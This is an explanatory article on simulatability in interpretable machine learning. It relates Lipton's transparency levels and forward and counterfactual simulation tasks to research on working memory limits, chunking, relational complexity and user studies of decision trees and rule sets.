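# Human cognitive limits and interpretable models: how many features a person can follow, and why simulatability matters

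## What does it mean for a person to simulate a model?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability in machine learning as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. This definition does not specify what counts as understanding. One demanding standard is that people understand a model when they can take the input, work through the calculation themselves, and arrive at the output the computer would give. Researchers call a model that allows this simulatable. This standard leads to the common claim that an interpretable model must have few inputs, each of which means something to the person reading it.

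### Models, features and weights

A model, in this sense, is a rule that turns inputs, called features, into a prediction. Features might include a house's floor area and age, or a loan applicant's number of late payments. A programmer picks the rule's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until the predictions fit a collection of past cases as closely as possible.

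The simplest common form is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* gives this example for house prices:

$$\text{price} = w_{\text{area}} \cdot \text{area} + w_{\text{age}} \cdot \text{age} + b$$

The two $w$'s are the weights, and $b$, the bias, is a fixed starting amount. Google's *Linear regression*, a module of an introductory course, gives an example with one feature. The model predicts a car's fuel efficiency in miles per gallon as 34 minus 4.6 for every thousand pounds the car weighs, so its prediction for a 4,000-pound car is 34 − 18.4 = 15.6. Each additional feature, such as horsepower or the number of cylinders, would add one more weight and one more multiplication.

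A decision tree sorts cases instead of adding. It starts from a single condition, the root, such as "more than two late payments?". The answer leads to one of two further conditions, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates this with a small tree of four conditions and five leaves. A case with x = 7, y = 12 and z = −3 goes through "x > 0" (yes), "y > 0" (yes) and "z > 0" (no) before reaching its leaf. The fourth condition is on another branch, so this case never reaches it.

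Neural networks, the models behind current AI systems, chain together many weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. A linear model is the smallest such network, with a single artificial neuron.

### Few inputs, and inputs a person can read

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call simulatability a very strong constraint, which a model can generally meet only when it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, favour sparse models, in which most weights are exactly zero so that few features matter, partly on the grounds that people can handle only 7±2 "cognitive entities" at a time. That figure comes from a 1956 psychology paper by George Miller, and whether it supports a limit on features depends on how working memory works.

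The other part concerns meaning. Murdoch and colleagues observe that features are easier to interpret when they mean more to the particular audience. A reader can calculate a score from two inputs labelled "V1" and "V2" and still learn nothing about loans or houses. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) treats meaning and tractability as separate premises. Each concept must mean the same thing to the user as it does in the model, and the model must combine concepts only in ways the user can tractably reason about. The paper's example of breaking the second premise is a rule with a thousand conditions, which no human could use even if every condition were clear.

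In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim drew a similar distinction between the form and the number of "cognitive chunks" in an explanation, and offered both as hypotheses for experiments to test. They also asked whether the two interact, since one chunk, such as a whole example case, can carry far more information than another, such as a single number.

Rudin and colleagues advocate small models, but they say that more sparsity does not always mean more interpretability. For loan decisions, they suggest that several small models, one for length of credit and another for history of default, might feed into a larger one. They also restrict the preference for sparsity mostly to tabular data, where each column already means something. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, because a classifier that looked at only a few pixels would hardly be easier to understand.

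### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Much of this literature starts from the definition of simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that papers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. The paper distinguishes three levels at which a model might be transparent.

Simulatability is a property of the whole model. Lipton writes that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. A more practical test is whether a person, given the input data and the model's parameters, can "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

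Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. For example, a decision tree node might be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requirement rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, even if those features are few. Lipton also warns that a weight can mislead even when its feature is clearly labelled, because its meaning depends on which other features the model includes. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

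Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, but in 2016 Lipton could point to no such guarantee for deep neural networks. The guarantee is useful to have before retraining a model on new data, but it has little to do with whether a person can follow the trained model, since even a linear model with a million weights has it.

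Researchers still design models to meet the first two levels. In *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) require that a biologist be able to carry out the computation for one example in reasonable time and that each part of the model have a clear meaning. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa et al. (2026) limit the depth of the decision trees in their benchmark to keep them simulatable.

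The weak point of Lipton's test is the word "reasonable", which he concedes is subjective. He suggests that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude, but even three orders of magnitude is the difference between one minute and nearly seventeen hours. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that the right amount of time depends on the job, since someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has to understand the model quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours or days on it.

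### The whole model and the single prediction

A second ambiguity is whether simulatability depends on the size of the whole model or on the work needed for one prediction. A full binary decision tree of depth five has 63 nodes (31 conditions and 32 leaves), but any one prediction needs only five comparisons. At depth ten, the tree has 2,047 nodes and a prediction needs ten comparisons. At depth twenty, it has more than two million nodes, and a person could still trace one case through it in a few minutes.

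Lipton concludes that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. Which one matters depends on what a person wants to know. A loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused needs only the five conditions on one path. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree ever refuses somebody because of their age must read all 31 conditions. The auditor could not do this by eye for the depth-twenty tree.

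In other models, a person has to work through a different share of the model to make one prediction. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce a list of seven if-then rules for predicting stroke within a year among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The rules apply in order, and the first match gives the answer. A patient over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body matches the first rule and gets a risk of 58.9%. A 75-year-old with none of the listed conditions matches only the last rule and gets 8.7%. The longest path therefore covers practically the whole list, which is manageable only because the list is so short. In a linear model of any size, each prediction uses every weight except those whose feature is zero, so the work per prediction nearly matches the size of the model.

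Trees do not always keep their paths short either. Huynh and colleagues consider the task of detecting whether the motif TATA occurs in a stretch of DNA. An ordinary tree can look at only one position of the sequence in each condition, so it has to grow deep to capture a pattern that spans four positions and may start at many different places. Each condition is easy to read ("is position 12 a T?"), but there are too many of them, and a single condition of the form "contains TATA" could replace them all. The two parts of the claim are therefore linked in practice, because the choice of features partly determines how many steps a person has to follow.

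### A linear score by hand

Suppose a lender uses this invented credit score:

$$\text{score} = 600 + 5 \times \text{account age} - 2 \times \text{debt ratio} - 30 \times \text{late payments}$$

A lender's model starts at 600, adds 5 points for each year of average account age, and subtracts 2 points for each percentage point of debt ratio and 30 for each late payment. The lender approves anybody who scores 550 or more. An applicant whose accounts are 8 years old on average, with a debt ratio of 35% and two late payments, scores 600 + 40 − 70 − 60 = 510 and is refused. The calculation takes three multiplications and three additions or subtractions, which many people could do in their heads. They could also work out that, for any applicant, one late payment lowers the score as much as 15 percentage points of debt ratio, and that six more years of average account age would offset it.

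If the score has forty features, the arithmetic is the same kind, and someone who needs ten seconds for each multiplication and addition finishes in under seven minutes with pen and paper. Read literally, Lipton's stepping-through test may well still pass the model. But the person can no longer contemplate the whole model at once. They keep a running total and finish with little idea which of the forty entries produced the result. General statements about the model also become harder to make, because many of the features will overlap (late payments, missed payments, accounts in arrears) and, as in the flu example, each weight describes the effect of its feature only with the other thirty-nine held fixed. Lipton's two phrasings, contemplating the model at once and stepping through it in reasonable time, agree on the three-feature score but give different answers for the forty-feature one.

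Rudin and colleagues also note that a model with 130 hand-typed inputs is more error-prone than one with 5. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, which could require over 130 variables. If a clerk mistypes one entry in a hundred, about 5% of five-entry forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 73% of 130-entry forms.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

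Researchers measure simulatability with two main kinds of prediction task, both named by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and must predict the model's output rather than the true answer. If a model values a house at 300,000 and the house sells for 400,000, the correct response is 300,000.

In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and answers a question about a change. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's main version, the person is asked what would have to be different for the model to give a desired result. For the applicant above, cutting the debt ratio from 35% to 15% adds 40 points and just reaches 550. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead show people an edited input and ask what the model will output for it. If the debt ratio falls to 20%, the score rises to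 540 and the lender still refuses. Hase and Bansal chose this version because it is easier to run at scale than one that requires people to invent edits. Most later work has used it too, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the term that way.

For the same model, one task can be much harder than the other. In a linear score with forty features, forward simulation takes forty multiplications, but a person who already knows the output can work out the effect of changing one feature with a single multiplication. In a tree, changing a feature leaves the prediction the same if no condition on the path uses that feature. If the root condition uses it, the case may move to the other half of the tree, which means four new comparisons in a tree of depth five. A feature can also matter on one branch and not on another. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable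 depends on the values of others. A plain linear score has no interactions.

The meaning of "simulatability" has changed along with these tasks. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which somebody can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. This is a different property from Lipton's because it does not require anyone to step through a calculation, so it can apply to a network of any size. A person may predict a network's outputs well without ever seeing a weight, after noticing that it refuses nearly everyone with three late payments. Someone with all forty weights on paper can reproduce every score exactly and still guess badly at a glance.

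### No class of model is simulatable by nature

Lipton argues that no linear model, rule list or decision tree is interpretable merely because of its type, and that a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. People often sort models by type anyway, treating linear models and decision trees as interpretable and neural networks as not.

A linear spam filter might have one weight for each of 10,000 words, and scoring an email with 200 different words would take 200 additions. A neural network with three inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output has only eleven numbers, and a person with a calculator can run it in a minute or two. The network is easier to simulate, but its two middle neurons may compute sums that match no named concept. The filter is easier to decompose because each weight belongs to a word. In the version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*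 later published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Lipton describes how linear models can lose simulatability when they have very many features and decomposability when their features are heavily engineered.

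## How many items can a person hold in mind, and how many can they relate at once?

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep available while thinking. The figure of 7±2 that Rudin and colleagues cite comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller drew on two kinds of experiment that had both produced numbers near seven, though he thought the agreement was a coincidence. Neither kind required participants to follow a calculation.

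### Miller's two sevens

In an experiment on absolute judgement, a person has to identify one stimulus at a time with nothing to compare it to. Miller's main example is a study by Pollack, whose listeners learned a number for each of several tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second. Pollack then played one tone at a time and asked for its number. The listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes.

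Miller expressed these results in bits. One bit is the information a person needs to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and $n$ bits are enough to pick one out of $2^n$. When Pollack increased the number of tones from 2 to 14, the information in the tones rose from 1 bit to 3.8 bits, but the information listeners' answers gave about them levelled off at about 2.5 bits. Since $2^{2.5} \approx 5.7$, a listener could reliably sort the tones into no more than about six classes. Figures for other senses were similar, with 2.3 bits for loudness (about five levels), 1.9 bits for the saltiness of water (about four) and 3.25 bits for the position of a pointer between two marks (about ten). Miller's average over all the simple stimuli he had data for was 2.6 bits, or 6.5 categories.

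This limit holds only along a single dimension. When Pollack and a colleague varied six properties of a sound at once, including its pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could tell about 150 sounds apart. They judged each property less precisely than they would have judged it alone, but they could tell more sounds apart overall.

The other kind of experiment measures the span of immediate memory, the longest list a person can repeat back after hearing it once. For many materials this is about seven items. If memory, like absolute judgement, held a fixed amount of information, the span should shrink sharply when each item carries more information. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so people should recall only two or three words. Hayes tested this by reading lists aloud at one item per second. People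 recalled about nine binary digits and five words. The span fell by less than half, even though a word carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit.

Miller concluded that the amount of information limits absolute judgement, while the number of items limits immediate memory, and that it would be "a fundamental mistake" to treat them as aspects of one process. His paper therefore gives little support for a ceiling of seven features in a model. A person with the model on paper doesn't have to read a weight off a shade of grey, where Pollack's limit would matter, or recite the weights after hearing them once, where the memory span would matter.

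### Chunks stretch the span

Miller also had to explain what counts as an item, since Hayes's five words could equally be counted as fifteen speech sounds. His answer was the chunk, a group of items that a person treats as one unit because it is familiar. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the example AWOLNASAMIA. Its eleven letters are far more than most people can repeat, but someone who knows the acronyms AWOL, NASA and MIA has only three chunks to remember.

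People can also build chunks on purpose. Miller describes how Sidney Smith taught volunteers to rename binary digits in groups. Take these eighteen digits:

101000100111001110

The 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 can be grouped in threes as 101, 000, 100, 111, 001 and 110. Naming each triple with a digit from 0 to 7 reduces the 18 items to six: 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6. Smith's volunteers studied a scheme like this for five or ten minutes, and their span for binary digits rose, though by less than the grouping should have allowed. Miller attributed this to their losing part of the next group while they were still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. He could remember 12 of the renamed digits, which accounts for 36 binary digits at three each.

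Practice increases a person's memory span only for the material practised. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* mentions a man who could repeat 80 digits in order but had an ordinary span of about seven for words.

The number of features in a model is a poor measure of how much a reader must hold in mind, because people can group several features into one item. An experienced loan officer may see three late payments, an account in arrears and a high debt ratio as a single familiar pattern, a borrower in trouble, while a newcomer sees three separate entries. Two people reading the same model may therefore hold different numbers of items in mind. People may also group the behaviour of a whole model in a similar way.

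### From seven to about four

People who group and rehearse items during a memory test may recall seven items while holding fewer than seven chunks. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) brought together results from many tasks and put the underlying limit at three to five chunks. Cowan regarded Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. The lower figure holds only when the experimenter keeps people from grouping and rehearsing.

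Chen and Cowan had people memorise lists of single words and well-learned word pairs while repeating an irrelevant word aloud to block rehearsal. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) reports that people recalled about three chunks however long the list was, and that each pair counted as one chunk, as a single word did.

Another way is to leave no time for grouping. In the visual array task, which Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, describe in detail, a person glimpses an array of $N$ coloured squares, sometimes for as little as 120 milliseconds. After a blank screen the array returns, and the person says whether one marked square has changed colour. Suppose they have kept $k$ of the squares in mind. With probability $k/N$ the marked square is one of these, and they answer correctly. Otherwise they guess "changed"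 with some probability $g$. Their rate of hits (noticing a real change) and of correct rejections (recognising that nothing changed) will then be

$$p(H) = \frac{k}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)g, \qquad p(CR) = \frac{k}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)(1 - g).$$

Adding the two removes the guessing, and what remains gives Cowan's formula:

$$k = N\,\big(p(H) + p(CR) - 1\big).$$

A person who sees eight squares and scores 75% hits and 70% correct rejections has kept 8 × (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) = 3.6 squares in mind. Young adults usually average between 3 and 4 on this task, although a few experiments have produced averages between 5 and 6.

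Morra and colleagues found that the estimate went up when people saw the squares for five seconds instead of 120 milliseconds, which suggests that they used the extra time to recode or group them. The study also examined a rival research tradition that still puts the limit near seven. Its tasks require people to keep track of operations as well as objects, and its supporters argue that Cowan's count leaves the operations out. In Morra and colleagues' experiments, the rival task gave an estimate about one unit higher than the brief array task. They concluded that both tasks draw on the same capacity, and that the array task uses one unit of it for the operation the person has to carry out. If they are right, a person doing mental arithmetic on a model can hold slightly fewer of its features in mind than a memory test would suggest.

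These figures vary with what is being remembered. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects spans of about eight for digits, six for concrete words, four to five for colours and only one to two for shaded cubes. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* discusses experiments in which people tended to recall less as lists grew longer, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. The best-fitting model allowed some chunks to break back into their parts.

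### Why the limit exists, and what it is a limit on

Psychologists have three main explanations for why working memory capacity is so small. One is that memories decay within seconds unless a person rehearses them, and a person can rehearse only so many before some are gone. Another is that items share a limited resource, either a few fixed slots or a supply that can be spread more thinly over more items. The third is that memories interfere with one another rather than fading on their own. Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues compared all three against the same findings in *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (2016). They judged decay untenable, at least for verbal material. They considered a shared resource possible but hard to reconcile with several findings, and thought interference explained the evidence best, though it also had difficulties.

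What people forget also matters for reading a model. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people memorise word lists of different lengths and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. People made more errors on longer lists, usually by picking another word from the same list and almost never one from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word went where. Someone reading the credit score from the previous section could make the same mistake by remembering that the weights are 5, 2 and 30 but attaching the 30 to the debt ratio.

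Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan asked whether the number of items or the number of groups sets the limit. Their 61 participants saw sequences of colours, shapes, symbols and grid positions, with a pause between groups, and had to reproduce everything in order. The first group always had three items, and the experiment varied what came after it. These are the average numbers of first-group items that people recalled, after a correction for guessing:

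| What people had to remember | Total items | Groups | Recalled from the first group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three items only | 3 | 1 | 2.60 |
| Three, then one | 4 | 2 | 2.44 |
| Three, then three | 6 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Three, then one, one and one | 6 | 4 | 2.08 |
| Three, then three, three and three | 12 | 4 | 1.54 |

With six items in total, people did slightly better when the items came in two groups than in four (2.24 against 2.08). With four groups, they did much better with six items than with twelve. In a later experiment without pauses, the advantage of fewer groups disappeared but the effect of the number of items remained, so grouping seems to help when the presentation marks the groups clearly. In the longest condition, people recalled about 4.6 of the 12 items.

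### Relating variables in a single step

To follow a model, a person has to combine items as well as hold them in mind. Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, proposed a separate measure for this called relational complexity, which is the number of variables a person has to relate in a single step. "John is smarter than Stan" relates two. Adding that Tom is smarter than John makes it three, because a person has to consider both statements together to work out the order. John could be first or second according to the first statement, and second or third according to the other. The subtraction 5 − 2 = 3 also relates three numbers, and a proportion, $a/b = c/d$, relates four. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two entities and most five-year-olds three, while the limit for young adults is four.

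In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to their critics, Halford and colleagues stress that the load depends on the most complex step, not on the total amount of information in the task. For example, a person can put eight objects in order by placing them one at a time, without relating more than three in any decision. Two critics, Chalmers and McGonigle, had assumed that this task would require relating all eight. Similarly, to check whether 4/8 = 12/24, a person can work out that each side is 0.5 and then compare the results. Halford and colleagues assume that people normally break problems up in this way and never process more at once than they need to.

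Breaking a problem up requires knowing how, and that can be the hard part. The reply compares two versions of the same problem:

- Suppose five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. What day is tomorrow?
- Solve $x + 5 - 2 - 1 = 6$.

If Sunday is day 1, the answer to both is 4, or Wednesday. Most people find the equation far easier because they learned the steps at school. To find any steps in the puzzle about days, they first have to represent its whole structure.

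Even someone who knows how to break problems into smaller parts cannot do so with some of them. Halford and colleagues' main example is an interaction between variables, which a person cannot understand by considering the variables one at a time because the effect of each depends on the others.

### Bar graphs of interactions

The number of quantities in an interaction grows quickly. Suppose people rate cakes that are either fresh or frozen and either chocolate or carrot. There are four kinds of cake, so a graph of the ratings has four bars. If fresh beats frozen by 1 point for chocolate and by 3 points for carrot, the two-way interaction is the difference between those differences:

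$$(y_{\text{fresh, carrot}} - y_{\text{frozen, carrot}}) - (y_{\text{fresh, chocolate}} - y_{\text{frozen, chocolate}}) = 3 - 1 = 2.$$

If the cakes can also be iced or plain, the graph needs eight bars. To find the three-way interaction, a reader compares the 2 for iced cakes with the result of the same calculation for plain ones. Each new variable with two values doubles the number of bars and adds another layer of comparison, so adding rich and low-fat versions makes sixteen bars, and a fifth variable makes thirty-two. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford described the four-way case as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars".

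In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain tested how many interacting variables people can relate at once. They recruited 30 academics who were used to interpreting graphs of interactions. Each problem paired a set of bar graphs with an incomplete verbal description of the interaction, which the participant had to complete. The interactions involved two to five variables, all fictitious so that participants could not rely on familiar chunks. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and performance on five-way interactions was no better than chance. Participants' confidence fell too, and *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, quotes comments such as "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track".

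Halford and his colleagues concluded from one experiment, with 30 people and one kind of problem, that a person can process at most four variables at once. Halford went far beyond this evidence when he told the university that people could not understand a five-dimensional world, but a later study did find the same general pattern.

Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a version of the task to 86 Chinese college students. They mainly wanted to test whether a warm-up exercise with analogies would help, but it made no significant difference to the number of correct answers, so the two groups can be combined. They compared two separate two-way interactions with a single three-way one, and two three-way interactions with a single four-way one. The problems in each comparison had the same number of bars, because more bars might make a graph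 harder to read regardless of how the variables interact. Every student answered two problems of each type.

| Problem | Bars | Both answers right | One right | Neither right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 75 of 86 | 8 | 3 | 24 s |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 65 of 86 | 14 | 7 | 36 s |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 63 of 86 | 18 | 5 | 52 s |
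| One four-way interaction | 16 | 50 of 86 | 23 | 13 | 65 s |

With sixteen bars on the screen in both cases, the number of students, out of 86, who solved both problems fell from 63 to 50 when they had to relate all four variables at once instead of two sets of three. Going from eight bars to sixteen, with three-way interactions throughout, made little difference (65 and 63). Students still did much better than chance on the four-way problems. Each problem had four possible answers, so a student who guessed had a one in sixteen chance of solving both, which would be about 5 students out of 86. Performance seems to decline gradually rather than drop sharply at four variables, though Du and Sun did not test five.

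The graphs and text stayed on the screen until the students answered, so they did not have to memorise anything. Relating more variables was still harder.

In another experiment, Du and Sun separated the number of steps from the number of things to relate. They gave 215 students a small sudoku-like puzzle, a four-by-four grid in which each of four shapes may appear only once in each row and column. Accuracy was 96% when students needed only a single row or column to find the answer, 90% when they had to combine one row with one column, and 60% when they had to consider several rows and columns together. Some puzzles also required an intermediate answer before the final one. This extra step made students slower (8.4 seconds against 5.9) but had no significant effect on accuracy.

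They also had 220 students put letters in order using a list of statements such as "B < G". Students scored 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four, although four took about 60% longer. A person can build up an ordering one letter at a time, so it makes sense that adding a fourth letter takes more time but hardly reduces accuracy.

### Relations that people overlook

A person may also fail to relate two quantities because they never compare them. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed people graphs with only four bars for 15 seconds and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Each graph contained something improbable, such as a phone battery that lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls, or a burger with fries that had fewer calories than the burger alone.

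When the two relevant bars were apart, 58% of viewers missed the oddity about the phone, compared with 32% when the bars were next to each other. For the oddity about the burger, the figures were 54% and 24%. For a graph of two children's heights, in which one child shrank between the ages of 10 and 12, they were 44% and 0%.

Anyone can hold four bars in memory, but four bars form six pairs, and Boger and Franconeri argue that people extract such relations slowly, perhaps one at a time. Their experiment measured what people happened to notice rather than the most they could notice, because the instructions asked only for two interesting patterns and didn't say which bars to compare. The experiment is still relevant to models, because a person who can see every weight may not compare the two that matter, and the layout can determine whether they do.

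### More information and more confidence

*Additional information* describes a study of people who had more information than they could easily combine. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1973) showed expert horse-race handicappers a list of 88 variables about horses and their past races. Each expert chose the 5 he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40. Slovic then gave them real data for 40 past races with the names removed. They predicted the top five horses in each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 items of information per horse, and rated their confidence each time.

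Their predictions were on average about as accurate with 40 items as with 5, but their confidence rose steadily as the information increased.

The flat accuracy is not clear evidence of limited working memory. The handicappers had picked their best five variables first, so the remaining 35 may have contained little new information, and a computer might not have gained much from them either. They were also predicting races, for which nobody knows the right formula, whereas a person predicting the output of an interpretable model can see its formula. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy does apply to models, however. A person who has looked through 40 features may feel that they understand a model better than somebody who has looked at five, but that feeling is weak evidence that they do.

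### Inspecting in turn and combining at once

Psychologists measure memory span by taking the material away before the person answers. A person reading a model usually still has it in front of them and can look back at any feature they have forgotten, so neither Miller's seven nor Cowan's four limits how many features they can inspect in turn. They are still limited in how many quantities they can combine in one step. Oberauer and colleagues see reasons to believe that working memory limits what people can process at once even when the information is in view. Du and Sun's students, who had their graphs on the screen throughout, are an example.

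A person can work through a linear model while relating only three numbers at a time, the two being multiplied or added and their result. As with the forty-feature score, extra features add more operations but don't make any of them harder.

A single feature's effect is easier to understand in a model that adds up eight yes-or-no features than in one with a full four-way interaction among four. The additive model has 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, but eight weights and a starting value describe them all. The interacting model has only 16 possible inputs, but it needs 16 separate numbers. If a late payment lowers the score by 30 points in the additive model, it does so for everybody. In the interacting model, the effect depends on the other three features, which can combine in eight ways, so there may be eight different effects. To say in general what a late payment does, a person has to relate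 all four features, which is about where the academics in Halford's study began to lose track.

The interacting model may be quicker to use for a single applicant. A person can find the right one of the 16 numbers in a table, or follow a decision tree through four conditions one at a time, without thinking about the interaction. General questions about the model are harder, such as the auditor's question in the previous section about whether a tree ever refuses somebody because of their age.

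Halford warned that people given too many variables may simplify the task by leaving some out. Someone reading a credit model with interacting features might see that a late payment lowered one applicant's score by 30 points and assume it does the same for everyone. They would get some applicants right, and might not realise that they had stopped simulating the model they were given. Only experiments with real models can show how often this happens, since the bar graphs, letters and horse races described here are at best stand-ins for them.

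## How does a person's ability to predict a model change as the model grows?

Several groups of researchers have tested people on models of different sizes, or on rules written to resemble models, instead of on bar graphs or horse races. They measured how well people could predict the output. People almost always took longer as the models grew. Their accuracy fell much less consistently, and in some experiments it did not fall at all. The results depend a lot on what grows, because a model can gain steps without gaining features.

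### Big trees and deep questions

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, separated the size of a decision tree from the work a person must do to answer a question about it. Their trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and amphibian, a subject chosen because every participant would know it. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and each condition had two to four possible answers. The participants were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students in Slovenia and Croatia. All 69 used the trees to classify animals, and 52 finished the survey.

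For each question, Piltaver and colleagues recorded the question depth, the number of conditions on the path to the deepest leaf a person has to reach. A question about a leaf directly below the root has a depth of one, however big the tree is.

Question depth mattered more than anything else Piltaver and colleagues varied. They compared classification questions that differed by one step in depth but came from trees with the same number of leaves and branches. People took significantly longer on the deeper question in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated it significantly harder in 16 of 18. Extra leaves also slowed people down, except on trivially shallow questions. Neither depth nor extra leaves made people less accurate at classifying. People answered 97.6% of these questions correctly, and the researchers attributed the remaining errors to random slips.

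The survey also asked other kinds of question about trees in the same range of sizes:

| What people had to do | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Say which properties must change to put an animal in a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

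The third task is close to counterfactual simulation. In the last task, a tree might put most birds in one leaf and a few flightless birds in another, and the person has to find both leaves and see where their paths split. Data-mining experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%, although no tree had more than 11 leaves. On trees this small, the kind of question affected accuracy far more than the tree's size did. The auditor in the first section, who needs to know something about the tree as a whole, would have a harder time than the loan applicant even with a small tree.

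A model's layout also affects how easily people can use it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared how accurately, quickly and confidently people used several formats for credit scoring. Business students with no experience of any of the formats classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did better with decision tables than with trees or rules. Piltaver and colleagues describe these tables as single-hit, meaning that exactly one entry applies to any case. A table can take up more space than a tree that makes the same predictions, but a person who has found the right entry can ignore everything else.

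### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested three ways a set of rules can become more complex. They used decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules in which a person looks for the rule that fits the case. The rules described the food preferences of aliens so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables for an alien that is calm, or that is grumpy when it rains. A second version had the same structure but recommended medicines for the aliens' symptoms.

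Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand so they could change one thing at a time. They varied the length of the decision set, the number of newly defined concepts in it, and how often conditions were repeated. Each participant did three tasks: work out a recommendation (forward simulation), check a recommendation, and say whether changing one input would change whether a recommendation was correct. The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not appear to have become distracted.

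They then estimated how many seconds each addition cost people who answered correctly:

| What grew | Sizes tested | Extra time for each one added (recipes) | Extra time for each one added (medicines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2, 5, 10 | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Terms in each rule's recommendation | 2, 5 | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| Newly defined concepts | 1, 3, 5 | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Appearances of each condition | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

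Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both versions, the effects of lines and terms in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither. Some developers of decision sets try hard to keep rules from overlapping, which amounts to reducing repetition, and Lage and colleagues suggest this effort would be better spent elsewhere.

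New concepts may have slowed people down so much more than extra lines partly because people could not skip the concepts. A person can pass over a line once they see that its conditions don't fit, but Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that every new concept was needed for the answer. Like the result on question depth, this suggests that material people have to work through slows them down more than material they can skip.

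Giving a new concept a name slowed people down, although Lage and colleagues had expected it to help. Half of the questions defined the concept on a separate line and used its name in the rules, while the other half spelled the concept out in full each time. People were about 8 seconds slower with the names in the recipe version and 13 seconds slower in the medical one. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may have to look in two places when a concept has a name, first for the rule and then for the definition.

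Lage and colleagues call these definitions "cognitive chunks", but they are not chunks in Miller's sense, because participants had not seen the concepts before and every question was about a different alien. The paper mentions earlier work by Schmid and others (2016) in which intermediate concepts sometimes did speed people up, when people could recognise them. If familiarity is what matters, combining several inputs into "history of default" could make a loan model easier for a loan officer to follow, while an equally compact combination with an invented name might be slower to use than the raw inputs.

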